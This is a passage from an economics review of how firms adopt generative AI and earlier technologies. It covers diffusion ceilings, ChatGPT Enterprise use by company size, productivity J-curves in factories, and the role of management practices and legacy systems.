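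In *The intra-firm diffusion of new process technologies* (Battisti and Stoneman, 2005), the same researchers examined why firms stop short of full use. In Mansfield's model, a firm that has converted 20% of its work is on its way to 100% and only needs more experience. Battisti and Stoneman found little support for this kind of learning. How far a firm went depended instead on how profitable the technology was for it, and they singled out the firm's size, its other technologies and its management techniques as factors. Size here affects how much of the technology is worth having, whereas in the railroad study it affects how fast a firm moves towards an end point that all firms share.

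The logistic curve can allow for this if it is multiplied by a ceiling K, the share of its work a firm would eventually convert. Suppose two firms each use a new tool for 15% of their work, but the first has a ceiling of 100% and the second has a ceiling of 16%, so it has almost finished. A forecaster couldn't tell them apart from a single survey, and one who assumed that both were slow would predict a lot of growth at the second firm that would never happen.

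Diesel locomotives were a simple case because they could replace nearly every steam locomotive, and they had almost done so by the 1960s. A chatbot is useful to a lawyer many times a day but hardly at all to a roofer, so the maximum useful level of chatbot use will differ widely between firms.

### ChatGPT use per employee

The best data on how deeply large firms use AI come from ChatGPT Enterprise accounts. Chatterji and colleagues compared American public companies that had bought the product, controlling for year, broad industry, and each company's revenue, assets and physical equipment per employee.

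The study's three measures of depth (the share of employees who use AI weekly, messages per employee, and text generated per employee) were all lower at companies with more employees. The estimates imply that a company with ten times as many employees as another has a share of weekly users about 8 percentage points lower, for example 12% instead of 20%, and gets roughly a fifth as much text from the model per employee. All three estimates are more than ten times their standard errors, which makes them far more certain than the size effects in the railroad and cash-machine studies.

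A fourth measure, messages per active user, hardly changed with company size. Someone who uses ChatGPT at a company of 50,000 sends about as many messages as someone at a company of 1,000. Larger companies therefore have proportionally fewer users, rather than more cautious ones. If their rules or training made everyone use the tool less, messages per user should be lower too.

The records cover only a company's own ChatGPT workspace, so some of the missing use may be happening elsewhere. Large companies may be more likely to buy from several AI providers or to build their own assistants.

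### Growth among existing customers

Among organizations that had bought ChatGPT Enterprise by June 2025, the amount of text the model produced grew almost fourfold by March 2026. The total for all customers grew sevenfold over the same period, so about half of the growth came from organizations that already had the product in June 2025.

In the early part of an S-curve, the converted share grows at a rate of roughly β a year. Fourfold growth in nine months would mean a β of about 1.8, which would take a firm from 10% to 90% in about two and a half years. The average railroad took nine years. This comparison overstates AI's speed because the fourfold growth is in the volume of text, not the share of work converted. Text per user can keep growing as people ask for longer documents, while the diesel share of a locomotive fleet can't exceed 100%.

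The timing of the growth also fits poorly with Mansfield's model. Use accelerated in early 2026 among all groups of customers, whether they had bought the product two years or a few months earlier. If each organization were only learning at its own pace, the earlier customers would have been further along the curve and would have accelerated at a different time. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the acceleration to developments that affected all customers, and better AI models are an obvious candidate.

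Fuentelsaz and colleagues wrote that perhaps the main weakness of the model they used is its assumption that a technology stays the same while it spreads. That assumption is plainly false for AI. Each better AI model increases the amount of work worth converting, so a firm can fall further below its ceiling even as its use grows. Because AI keeps changing, the history of diesels and cash machines is a better guide to which firms will be slower than to how many years they will take.

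### Functions, tasks and unofficial use

In the Census Bureau's AI supplement, 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions, which leaves about 8% of all American firms using it in four or more. Adopters most often used it in sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%), and information technology (41%), according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

Firms also tended to use AI for few tasks, with about 65% limiting it to three or fewer. The leading uses of generative AI were writing, analyzing documents and searching for information, which one person can do with a chatbot without changing anyone else's work.

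The 57% is a share of firms, and most American firms are tiny, so it is not good evidence about large companies. Three functions may be all that a plumbing business with four employees has, but they would be a small part of a manufacturer with 20 departments. Counting functions therefore makes AI use in small firms look less extensive than it is, just as counting users per employee can make it look more extensive.

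Some employees use AI at firms that have not formally adopted it. Staff used AI in their tasks at 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms used it in a business function, so at least 5% of firms had staff who used AI while the firm itself reported no use. These firms employ at least 9% of workers, by the same subtraction with employment weights (41% less 32%). The true shares are higher, because some firms that had adopted AI had no staff using it for their tasks.

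These firms account for a larger share of workers than of firms, which may mean that unofficial use is more common in bigger organizations. But both figures are minimums, so the comparison proves little. Unofficial use is also not necessarily forbidden. The owner of a small shop who asks a chatbot to polish an email may not think of this as the business using AI in marketing. At a bank, unofficial use may come from staff who paste text into a personal account because the official tool has not reached their department.

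If employees at large companies often use personal chatbot accounts for work, the ChatGPT Enterprise data exaggerate how far those companies lag. A company that gives licenses to 2,000 of its 40,000 employees can have at most 5% of its staff active in the official workspace, however many of the others use a chatbot on their phones. The company would still be slow in an important way, because it can't connect those private accounts to its own data or build new procedures around them.

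### Slow organizations or unsuitable jobs

A large company can have a smaller share of its employees using AI than a small one without being slower to adopt it. Suppose one restaurant company licenses its brand to other owners and has 1,000 employees, 800 of them at desks. Another runs its own restaurants and has 50,000 employees, of whom 2,500 work at desks and the rest cook, serve and clean. If half of the desk workers at each company use ChatGPT every week, weekly use is 40% of all employees at the smaller company and 2.5% at the larger one, even though the tool has reached the same share of the people who can use it at both.

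Chatterji and colleagues partly allowed for this by comparing companies in the same broad industry with similar amounts of physical equipment per employee. Companies with more equipment per employee did have fewer messages per employee, as expected if chatbots are less useful in factories than in offices. The effect of size remained. But both restaurant companies would fall in the same broad industry, and cooks and waiters don't need much more equipment than office workers, so the adjustment would miss most of the difference between the two companies.

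The researchers had job titles for many users. At the average organization, managers and directors made up about 24% of weekly users six months after the purchase, and early-career workers and trainees about 7%. Early-career workers who used the tool sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user in the same firm. However, the researchers did not know how many employees in each job had no activity, so nobody can calculate what share of a company's accountants or engineers use ChatGPT, or whether that share is lower at larger companies.

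The older studies help a little here because their design avoids this problem. Mansfield measured each railroad against its own fleet, and Fuentelsaz and colleagues measured each bank against its own estimated ceiling, so a bank with many employees who never handled cash would not have looked slow for that reason. Larger organizations were still slower in both studies, though the evidence was weak in each. Zhu and colleagues also found that size made it harder for firms to turn online business into a routine, after allowing for their resources. AI is unlikely to be an exception, so some of the ChatGPT gap probably reflects slower spread inside large firms. But that gap is much clearer than any in the older studies, most likely because large and small firms have different kinds of jobs.

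If large companies are merely slow, the share of their desk workers who use AI should be lower than at small companies now and should catch up over the next few years. If they instead have more jobs that AI does not suit, the share among desk workers should already be about equal, and the gap across all employees should last until AI becomes useful in kitchens, warehouses and hospital wards. OpenAI and its customers could test this by matching accounts to staff lists. Until someone does, anyone who treats 12% weekly use at a very large company as a measure of its slowness will probably expect too much growth from its chatbot licenses, and will blame its managers for low use that is partly due to the kind of work its employees do.

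## The unmeasured investment that makes a technology pay

Even where AI suits the work, the price of the tool is usually a small part of what a firm spends to use it. A chatbot seat might cost $300 a year. If an employee who costs the firm $50 an hour spends an hour a week learning the tool, checking its answers and rewriting old templates, that time costs about $2,500 a year, more than eight times the price of the seat. Reorganizing a whole department around AI takes far more staff time. In return, the firm gets intangible capital, meaning lasting assets without physical form, such as procedures, software, usable data and know-how.

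Accountants record most of this time as ordinary wages, so the investment rarely appears in company accounts or national statistics. Firm size could increase or decrease the investment, because large firms already own more intangible capital but also have more established procedures to take apart.

### Computers, reorganized work and skilled staff

The standard evidence comes from an earlier technology, the business computer. Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002), in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, tested whether computers, reorganized work and new products were complements, meaning each is worth more to a firm that also has the others. In the 1999 version, they described the reorganized work as broader responsibilities for front-line staff, less centralized decisions and more self-managing teams.

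For example, a repair company can give its technicians tablets that show each customer's history. The tablets save little time if a technician still has to phone a supervisor before replacing a part. Letting technicians decide is risky if they can't see the history. The company gains most by providing the tablets, letting technicians decide, and employing technicians who can judge when a part needs replacing.

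The researchers tested for this effect by checking whether firms with more computers and more reorganized work also employed more skilled staff, and whether firms that combined these changes produced more than the separate gains would predict. The firm-level data supported both. But the researchers compared existing firms rather than running an experiment, and good managers may computerize, reorganize and hire well for unrelated reasons, which would look much like complementarity. If the effect is real, a firm that buys only the technology should expect little from it, and an average across all buyers will mix firms that also reorganized and hired skilled staff with firms that did not.

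### Why productivity seems to fall first

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, explained how this hidden investment distorts productivity statistics. While firms are building intangible capital, the statistics count the effort as a cost but don't count the new capital as output, so measured productivity falls below the true figure. Later, the capital helps produce goods and services but isn't recorded as an input, so the extra output looks like a productivity gain and the measured figure rises above the true one. This dip and later rise give the J-curve its name.

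A hypothetical firm has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 of services a year. For two years, it uses 10% of staff time to redesign its work, and from the third year the new procedures add $500,000 a year to sales. For simplicity, staff time is the only recorded input and the procedures do not go out of date.

| Invented figures | Services sold | Intangible capital built | Measured productivity | True productivity |
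|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10.0m | none | 100 | 100 |
| Year 1 | $9.0m | $1.0m | 90 | 100 |
| Year 2 | $9.0m | $1.0m | 90 | 100 |
| Year 3 onward | $10.5m | none | 105 | 100 |

In each of the first two years, the staff still produce $10 million of value, but $1 million of it is for the firm's own use and goes unrecorded. From the third year, the extra $500,000 is a 25% annual return on the $2 million asset they built, much as rent is the return on a building. If the asset is counted as output when the staff build it and as an input when they use it, productivity stays the same throughout.

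The firm gives up $2 million in sales and earns it back by the end of year six. An executive looking back on the first three years would see two bad years and one slightly good one, and reasonably report no gain. That may explain some of the 89% of executives who told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not affected their sales per employee. But an executive whose redesign had failed would give the same answer. During the dip, the accounts look the same whether the firm is building an asset or wasting its time, so people can use the J-curve to excuse almost any disappointing technology.

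Changes in the pace of investment cause the distortion. If a firm put the same share of staff time into redesign every year, its measured productivity would eventually stabilize, because the unrecorded effort and the unrecorded asset would both have stopped growing.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that US total factor productivity, which is output relative to labor and capital combined, would be 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017 if it counted the intangible capital tied to computer hardware and software. Their 2018 working paper put the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004, so official figures understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year in between. If the estimates are right, decades after firms began buying computers, they were still building the related intangible capital faster than they were benefiting from it. Researchers cannot observe most of this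 capital directly, so the size of the gap depends on how they infer it.

### American factories that started using AI

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for the J-curve inside individual businesses. They worked with the Census Bureau on surveys of manufacturers and linked the answers to records of output and costs. One sample covered about 28,500 factories in 2021, which on average had 172 employees and were 29 years old. For the other, they followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017 and then traced their growth to 2021.

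The AI in these factories predates chatbots. It includes cameras that spot defective products and software that forecasts sales or schedules maintenance. About 23% of plants used any of it in 2021, and it covered only about 8% of production. Managers' most common reason for not using AI or for delaying it was cost (43%), followed by the lack of a suitable use (28%).

The researchers combined each plant's uses of AI into an index. In the 2021 sample, plants whose index was one standard deviation higher (a common measure of the spread between plants) were an estimated 1.3% less productive, after allowing for size, age, equipment, management and other technologies. When the researchers compared each firm with itself between 2012 and 2017, the loss was about 2%.

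Another method estimated a productivity loss of 44%. Plants whose managers did not name a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle used more AI, and the method treats this difference as something like a natural experiment, which works only if the managers' answer has no other connection to productivity. The estimate applies only to plants that adopted AI because they had the expertise, which made up about 3% of the sample and were less digitized than average. The same method implies a loss of about $11 million a year, roughly the average plant's entire profit. McElheran and colleagues say that the 44% does not represent plants that would have adopted AI anyway, and the 1 to 2% is a much better guide to an ordinary factory. An April 2025 version of their paper gave the 44% loss as about 60 percentage points, apparently because they had read a logarithmic estimate as a percentage.

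These losses were more than an accounting error. Factories that used more AI accumulated more half-finished goods, which suggests that the stages of production were no longer well coordinated. They also acquired more robots and cut staff in the short run. The firm in the invented example above has an unrecorded asset to show for its lower sales, but a factory with half-finished goods piling up has become worse at producing, at least for a while.

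The evidence of recovery is weaker. Firms one standard deviation higher on the AI index in 2017 had 0.8% more employment growth by 2021, 0.5% more sales growth and 0.3% more growth in sales per worker. That 0.3% gain makes up less than a fifth of the earlier productivity loss of about 2%, though the comparison is rough because the two periods use different productivity measures. The recovery figures also include only firms still in business in 2021, and the researchers warn that they are probably too favorable.

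### Losses by age and by size

In the 2012–2017 data, the estimates imply that greater AI use raised productivity by about 1% at a 10-year-old firm but lowered it by 2% at a 25-year-old firm and 4% at a 50-year-old firm. The effect turned negative at a firm age of about 13 years. Between 2017 and 2021, AI use was associated with faster sales growth at firms up to about 40 years old, so the benefits seem to have reached older firms over time.

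McElheran and colleagues think older factories owe more of their productivity to accumulated routines, which AI disrupts. About half of the productivity loss at plants over 25 years old came from dropping established management practices, such as reviewing performance figures with front-line staff. McElheran told MIT Sloan that the change AI requires "introduces friction, particularly for established firms".

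The researchers held size constant in every estimate, so their results do not show whether a factory of 1,000 people loses more than an equally old factory of 100. They found that a plant's productivity rose when other plants in the same firm used AI, by about 40% for plants that did not use it themselves. This estimate comes from the same method as the 44% loss, so its magnitude deserves the same caution. The direction makes sense, since a company with ten factories can test a system in one and apply the lessons in the other nine, which a company with one factory cannot do.

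McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, found that larger plants were also more likely to use AI, as were plants with cloud computing and software that forecasts from past data. Neither older in-house computer equipment nor a plant's earlier productivity predicted use. Firms that aimed to grow through new products and markets also had smaller losses than others, but firms that competed on low cost did not.

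### Assets that firms already owned

Some firms had made much of the necessary investment before generative AI arrived. Chatterji and colleagues measured that investment for American public companies using selling, general and administrative spending, the accounting line that covers most managers' pay, marketing and training. They added up past spending, wrote off 20% a year, and divided the total as of 2021 by the number of employees.

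Companies with more of this accumulated spending were more likely to buy ChatGPT Enterprise in 2024 or 2025. A company with twice as much per employee was about 1.4 percentage points more likely to buy in a given year (a coefficient of 0.020 on a logarithmic scale). That is considerable, since only about 3% of the companies in the data were buyers. Among companies with similar accumulated spending, those with twice as many employees were also about 1.4 points more likely to buy, so large companies' earlier investment does not fully explain why they buy first.

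The link is weaker outside technology. When the researchers left out the information sector and the manufacturing sectors that do the most research, the coefficient fell to 0.010, with a standard error of 0.007, which is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Accumulated research spending still predicted buying, though its coefficient was small (0.003). The main measure is also crude, because it counts head-office rent and executive bonuses along with training. The results cover only which companies buy the product, not whether they get more out of it.

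Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, studied an investment that firms made for reasons unrelated to AI. When they hired remote workers during the pandemic, many had to move data to the cloud, improve security and recruit more technical staff, all of which could later help them use generative AI. Schubert measured remote work and the use of generative AI from American job advertisements. Because modern firms might favor both, he relied on differences in how much pressure firms faced to offer remote work from rival employers in the same labor markets.

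Schubert estimated that a firm whose share of remote hiring in 2021–2022 was 10 percentage points higher mentioned generative AI in an extra 0.4% of its job advertisements in 2023–2024. Comparing occupations within the same firm gave a figure of 0.7%. Advertisements record only what a firm formally asks for, so they miss an accountant who uses a chatbot without being asked to. The effect was larger in firms that later ordered staff back to the office. Schubert takes such an order as a sign that remote work had gone badly, and suggests that these firms turned to AI to solve the problem. The link between remote work and AI may therefore come partly from problems that remote work caused, and not only from the systems and skills it left behind.

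### What one employee can change alone

Buying a tool changes something even when no work is reorganized. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in an experiment with 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A randomly chosen half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's email, document and video meeting programs. The researchers, several of whom work for Microsoft, tracked how long people spent in each program but did not see the content.

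| Hours per week | Before the trial | Change from having the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.7 | 1.3 fewer |
| Blocks of 30 minutes or more without email | 26.2 | 1.4 more |
| Video meetings | 5.2 | no clear change |
| Writing in Word | 1.6 | no clear change |

People who used the assistant in at least half of the weeks saved more time on email, about 3.6 hours. An employee can decide alone how to deal with an inbox, but shortening a weekly meeting requires persuading everyone who attends, and taking on more reports requires agreeing on a new division of work. Workers used the assistant most often in meetings, yet the meetings took as long as before. Dillon and colleagues considered whether people had saved time in some meetings and used it to hold others, but the mix of meetings hardly changed. Documents with several authors were finished about 14% sooner, but even this may not have required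 anyone else to change, because an employee can use the assistant alone to catch up on colleagues' edits.

The trial could not show what happens when a whole team changes how it works. Each firm could buy at most 300 licenses, and the typical participant had only one close colleague with the tool. The behavior of workers who had more colleagues with the tool was not clearly different, but even in their teams only 37% of colleagues had it on average.

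Workers with a license used the assistant in 6% of weeks at the firm with the lowest use and 75% at the firm with the highest. The firm a person worked for explained about twice as much of the variation in use as their earlier work habits did, and more than five times as much as their industry did. All 66 firms were large and had volunteered, so size can't explain the twelvefold difference. Dillon and colleagues suggest training or management as possible causes, but they had no data on either.

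The 1.3 hours saved on email is about 3% of a 40-hour week. Workers did not complete more documents with the time, so the saving would show up in a firm's accounts only if managers gave them other work or employed fewer people. Staff can therefore find an assistant useful for years while executives correctly report no effect on sales per employee.

### Which firms report a return

Most firms still report little financial benefit. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August 2026, found that 37% of companies saw some effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not grown. Yotzov and colleagues found a lower share, 11%, reporting any effect on sales per employee, partly because lower costs can raise profit without raising sales.

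A share that stays flat while AI use spreads would fit a J-curve if new users enter the dip as fast as earlier ones leave it. The share could also stay flat because most projects fail and firms keep starting new ones. Distinguishing these explanations would require surveying the same firms for several years and recording when each began reorganizing its work. Few surveys have done this for generative AI.

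Among public companies, the heaviest users of ChatGPT Enterprise had higher revenue and market value per employee than light users, even after Chatterji and colleagues adjusted for industry and size. Light users looked much like companies that had not bought the product. The gap between heavy and light users is poor evidence of a return, since a company that earns more per employee can more easily afford licenses and training for everyone.

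*The Innovation Tax* (2026), a study of American banks, claims to find a J-curve for generative AI. Return on assets (profit as a share of everything a bank owns) was 0.10 percentage points below that of comparable banks in the quarter before adoption and 0.30 points above it in the quarter of adoption. The timing is hard to believe because the study dates adoption from the first mention of generative AI in a bank's regulatory filings, and no bank redesigns its work and collects the benefit within one quarter. The 0.4-point jump is also very large for an industry that typically earns about 1% on its assets. Banks may just be more willing to discuss AI with investors in a good quarter.

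### More assets, but more to rebuild

Large firms' assets can lower the cost of the redesign, while their old procedures can raise it, and either effect can outweigh the other. In the earlier example, the firm gave up $1 million in sales for each year of redesign and then gained $500,000 a year. If it already had good data and trained staff and needed only one year, it would earn back the cost two years after finishing. If it had to run old and new procedures side by side and needed four years, it would earn back the cost eight years after finishing, even with the same technology and the same annual gain.

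The evidence that existing assets help is mostly about adoption, while the evidence on rebuilding is about returns. In American factories, age caused the harm, and size on its own may even have helped, since plants gained from AI use elsewhere in their firm. On that evidence, a large firm founded in the past 15 years should be in the best position, and an old firm with a single site in the worst. A large old firm has the most assets to draw on but also the most to replace, so it will probably buy early and wait longer for a return. How much longer is uncertain, because the factory results come from machine vision and forecasting software, which disrupt a production line far more than a chatbot disrupts an office.

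Large firms can also survive the dip more easily, just as they can bear a failed project. The recovery figures leave out firms that closed, so if small manufacturers that adopted AI closed more often than large ones, the figures make AI look like a safer investment for small firms than it was.

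## Management practices and the decision to adopt

Well-managed firms are more likely to start using AI, and large firms tend to be better managed, so management probably explains part of large firms' lead in first adoption. British figures suggest it explains roughly a third. Much less is known about what good management does after a firm starts, because most of the evidence is only on whether a firm or worker uses AI at all.

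### Scoring management

Economists measure management by asking structured questions about what managers actually do, an approach that Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen popularized in 2007. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) uses it in its Management and Expectations Survey. The questions cover four subjects:

- continuous improvement, meaning whether the firm fixes problems only as they arise or changes its procedures to prevent them
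- key performance indicators (KPIs), meaning how many measures of performance it tracks and how often managers and staff review them
- targets, meaning how it sets goals, tells staff about them and links them to bonuses
- employment practices, meaning how it promotes, trains and deals with people who perform badly

Each answer earns between 0 and 1, and the firm's score is the average.

Larger firms usually score higher, partly because they need formal practices more. The owner of a workshop with 12 employees can see who works well without a monthly report, but the head of a company of 2,000 cannot. A small firm's low score may therefore mean that it is informal rather than badly run. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012), in *Americans Do IT Better*, likewise did not assume that a higher score meant better management.

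### American-owned firms and computers

Bloom and colleagues asked why computers had done more for productivity in the United States than in Europe. American output per hour grew by 1.3% a year from 1980 to 1995 and by 2.2% a year from 1995 to 2006. Europe's growth slowed from 2.3% to 1.4%, although computers cost about the same there. Either the United States was a better place to use computers, perhaps because of its larger market or lighter regulation, or American firms had management practices that suited them.

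To separate the two explanations, the researchers studied American-owned businesses in Europe, which had American management but a European environment. In their model, output depends on computers raised to the power α + σO, where O measures a firm's management practices and σ measures how much those practices make computers more useful. If α is 0.02 and σ is 0.01, 10% more computers raises output by about 0.2% at a firm with O equal to 0 and by about 0.4% at a firm with O equal to 2. The second firm also has more reason to buy computers, so the model predicts which firms will adopt a technology as well as which will benefit from it.

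Among more than 11,000 British establishments, those owned by American multinationals got more output from their computers than those owned by other multinationals. Establishments used computers more productively after American companies took them over, but not after other foreign companies did. American buyers may have picked better targets, but the comparison with other foreign buyers makes this less likely to be the full explanation. In a smaller set of firms from seven European countries, practices for hiring, firing, promoting and rewarding people accounted for most of the American advantage.

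### British firms in 2020 and 2023

In *More than just plug and play*, Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked whether management also predicts AI use. They matched firms' management scores from the 2020 survey with their answers about AI in 2023, so AI bought after ChatGPT appeared could not have raised the scores. But the 2020 survey had no question about AI, and some of the 2023 users may already have had it in 2020.

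The researchers compared firms that used AI with firms that considered it applicable to their business but had neither tested nor used it. They left out the 50% of firms that said AI was not applicable, the 9% that had only tested it and the 14% that did not know. These exclusions and missing answers reduced the baseline sample to 1,292 firms, about a third of which used AI.

Firms that scored 0.1 higher were 2.6 percentage points more likely to use AI, after allowing for size, age, industry, region and productivity. A difference of one standard deviation in the score (0.16) therefore goes with a difference of about 4 points. Matching firms in the top half of the scores with similar firms in the bottom half gave a difference of 5 to 10 points, depending on the method.

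Management practices have a real but modest effect on AI adoption. AI users had an average management score of 0.61 and non-users 0.59, and the two groups overlapped almost completely. The whole statistical model explained only about 2% of the variation in AI use, so a firm's management score is a poor predictor of whether it will adopt AI.

Most of the difference in AI use may be between firms with bad management and firms with ordinary management. In its own analysis of all firms in the 2023 survey, ONS (2025) estimated that an otherwise average firm had a 2% chance of using AI if its management score was at the 10th percentile, 8% at the median and 10% at the 90th percentile.

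### Monitoring and the other practices

Coyle and colleagues also tested each part of the score separately and concluded that monitoring, meaning KPIs and targets, mattered most. Poquiz and Nguyen (2026), in *Why AI is not just 'plug and play' for businesses*, suggest three reasons: a firm that tracks its performance already collects data, it may want AI to track performance better, and its departments have agreed measures that help them coordinate a project.

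| Rise in the chance of using AI as a score goes from 0 to 1, in percentage points | 2020 scores | 2020 scores, allowing for use of data analysis | 2023 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPIs | 21.9 | 13.7 | 20.0 |
| Targets | 16.5 | 13.6 | 18.4 |
| Continuous improvement | 9.6 | 6.2 | 24.7 |
| Employment practices | 8.3 | 3.9 | 2.8 |

The ranking is fragile. With the 2020 scores, only KPIs and targets had statistically significant effects, but the uncertainty around each estimate is larger than most of the gaps between the estimates. The KPI effect was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for how many kinds of data analysis a firm used. With the 2023 scores and a larger sample, continuous improvement came first. Coyle and colleagues suspect that AI had by then changed some firms' management, which is possible, but they can't confirm it with these data. The evidence is most consistent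 for targets, but it is weaker for any single practice than for the score as a whole.

### Whether AI is a special case

The researchers found no link between management scores and the use of robots, specialized software or specialized equipment. The link with cloud computing was less than half as strong as the link with AI. The researchers take this as evidence that AI makes unusual demands on management, and that a high score is not simply a sign of a good firm that adopts every technology.

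That conclusion depends on leaving out firms that called a technology not applicable. About 93% of the remaining firms already used specialized software, which left almost no variation for management to explain. When the researchers put the excluded firms back in, a rise in the management score from 0 to 1 predicted increases of 30 percentage points each in software and cloud use, and 21 points in AI use. The score also predicted the use of specialized equipment. ONS likewise found that the use of all five technologies rose with the management score.

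It is hard to say which sample is better. A roofer who calls AI irrelevant may be right, and it would be unfair to count that answer as a management failure. But a manager who has never looked for uses may give the same answer, and 39% of firms told ONS that difficulty identifying uses was a barrier. Robots are the fairest comparison because about as few firms used them as used AI. In the wider sample, management was linked about three times as strongly to AI use as to robot use, so AI seems to depend more on management.

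The British results have other limits. One person answered for each firm and decided what counted as AI, although the questionnaire gave a definition and examples. Only 27% of the businesses that ONS contacted in 2023 responded, and larger, better-managed firms were more likely to answer both surveys. ONS left out finance, where AI use is high, and firms with fewer than 10 employees, which make up most of the firms in the American Census figures. Most importantly, the data come from early in AI's adoption, when about 9% of British firms used it. Coyle and colleagues acknowledge that they may have measured what it takes to adopt any new technology, and that cloud computing and software may differ from AI only in being further along.

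### Who decides on new products

ONS asked firms with more than one site whether head office or the individual sites made certain decisions. Among the 574 such firms in the study's sample, those that decided on new products and services only at head office were 5.6 percentage points less likely to use AI than those that let sites decide. Multi-site firms whose management scores are one standard deviation apart differ in their likelihood of using AI by about the same amount. The gap between head-office and site decision-making was similar in the larger 2023 sample, at 4.3 points.

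Local staff may know better where AI would help. A hotel manager, for example, can see that guests keep asking the same questions at midnight, while head office may see only the monthly staffing cost. But Coyle and colleagues warn that decentralization may be a proxy for something else. A franchise chain's sites may differ so much that they would try new things regardless of who had formal authority. Firms that decentralized product decisions were also more likely to use robots, so the pattern is not limited to AI.

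About 60% of the multi-site firms in the sample kept these decisions at head office. So although a large company has many places where someone might find a use for AI, the people there often lack the authority to act on it.

### Europe and the United States

The transatlantic gap has returned with AI. For *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries. They found that in early 2026, 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32% of European workers. Differences in workers' age, education, sex, occupation, industry and workplace size accounted for about 55% of the gap.

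The researchers measured management by asking workers whether their employer rewarded good performance, promoted people for it and acted when someone performed badly. Workers whose employers scored one standard deviation higher were 9.6 percentage points more likely to use AI. This link disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether the employer encouraged AI use, provided AI tools and offered training. Performance pay does not seem to push workers to find AI on their own. Firms that manage performance closely are also more likely to encourage staff to use AI and to give them the tools.

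Employer encouragement was the strongest predictor of whether workers used AI. Among workers whose employer provided neither tools nor training, 47% of those who were encouraged used AI, compared with 10% of those who weren't. Among workers given tools but no encouragement or training, 21% used it. Training made no clear difference after accounting for tools and encouragement. Differences in encouragement alone accounted for about 80% of the gap in AI use between Europe and the United States.

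That figure probably overstates the effect of encouragement. A worker who uses AI every day is more likely to remember a manager recommending it, and managers recommend it most where it is already useful. Bick and colleagues do not claim to have shown causation. Still, the employer also made a large difference in the Microsoft Copilot trial, where everyone studied had the tool.

Sadun (2026), in *Discussion of Mind the Gap*, asked whether employers in some countries encourage AI less because they are adapting sensibly to labor laws and regulation, or because poor information, staff resistance and too little experimentation hold them back. Sadun, who co-wrote the study of American multinationals, also argued that generative AI makes experiments by ordinary staff more valuable than earlier technologies did, because firms don't know in advance which tasks it will suit. This would explain why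 both encouragement and local decisions on products are associated with more AI use.

### How much of the size lead is management

The British figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the size gap management explains, although none of these studies reports the effect of firm size with and without management in the model. Coyle and colleagues cite a gap in AI adoption of about 10 percentage points between large and smaller firms. In their wider sample, which includes firms that called AI not applicable, firms with a management score one standard deviation higher were 3.4 percentage points more likely to use AI than firms of similar size. If large firms score one standard deviation higher than small ones, management accounts for about a third of the gap. The share would be larger if small firms cluster at the bottom of the scores, where ONS found the steepest rise in adoption, and smaller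 if the score partly reflects other strengths, such as capable staff.

In the narrower sample of firms that thought AI applied to them, the breakdown by size implies that about 34% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 39% of those with 10 to 19 and about 30% of those in between. Large firms therefore had no clear lead in this sample, even before any adjustment for management. Their lead in the full survey probably comes mostly from being more likely to see a use for AI, which fits the earlier argument that a firm with more departments has more chances to find one. However, the firms that answered both surveys may not be typical.

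Worker surveys also complicate the idea that large organizations use AI less deeply. Bick and colleagues found that 53% of American workers at sites with more than 250 employees used AI, against 26% at sites with fewer than 10. These shares reflect both first adoption and depth of use, and include people who use AI without their employer's knowledge. The ChatGPT Enterprise data, in which use per employee fell with size, cover only buyers of one product, mostly large companies. Both findings could hold if use rises with size up to a few hundred employees and then falls among companies with thousands. Differences in occupation would also explain some of the gap between small and large sites, since many very small workplaces are shops and restaurants.

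### Whether the same practices slow later steps

A firm that measures its work closely may find it easy to justify an AI project but hard to let staff change how they work. The evidence on this is thin and mixed. Among British firms that planned in 2023 to adopt AI the next year, 48% of those in the top tenth for management scores did so, against 31% of those with median scores and 17% of those in the second-lowest tenth. Good management therefore seems to help firms carry out their plans. But in a comparison of 849 firms, management scores did not differ clearly between those that used AI and those that had only tested it, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizable effect in either direction.

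Evidence from American factories is more worrying. Older plants that used AI lost productivity, partly because they stopped reviewing key performance indicators (KPIs). If tracking KPIs helps a firm decide to buy AI, and the AI then disrupts that tracking, a well-managed firm has more to lose during the change than one that never tracked KPIs.

Better-managed firms were also more likely to name uncertainty about regulation (7% in the top tenth, 3% in the bottom tenth) and a lack of skills (21% against 12%) as barriers to AI. They may have stricter controls, or may have looked into AI far enough to discover these barriers.

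The ONS comes closest to testing controls directly by asking whether a site needs head office's permission to buy equipment or other capital assets costing more than £1,000. About 55% of the multi-site firms required it, and they were only 1.3 percentage points less likely to use AI than the others, a difference well within the margin of error. But a chatbot subscription may not count as a capital purchase, and the comparison covers only whether a firm uses AI anywhere. Such rules could still matter a great deal when a firm tries to extend AI from one team to fifty.

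## Old systems and the cost of replacing them

Even a well-managed firm has to fit AI into the computer systems it already runs. Integration cost, the time and money this takes, arises mostly when a tool has to look up or change the organization's own records. It depends more on how many different systems an organization has than on how many people it employs. The best evidence comes from the early 1990s, when the American organizations with the most complicated computing were the slowest to leave their mainframes, the large central computers that ran payrolls, bookings and accounts. AI can now write much of the code that replaces an old system, but people still have to check it and put it into use, which is now the slow part.

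### Why old systems are expensive to connect

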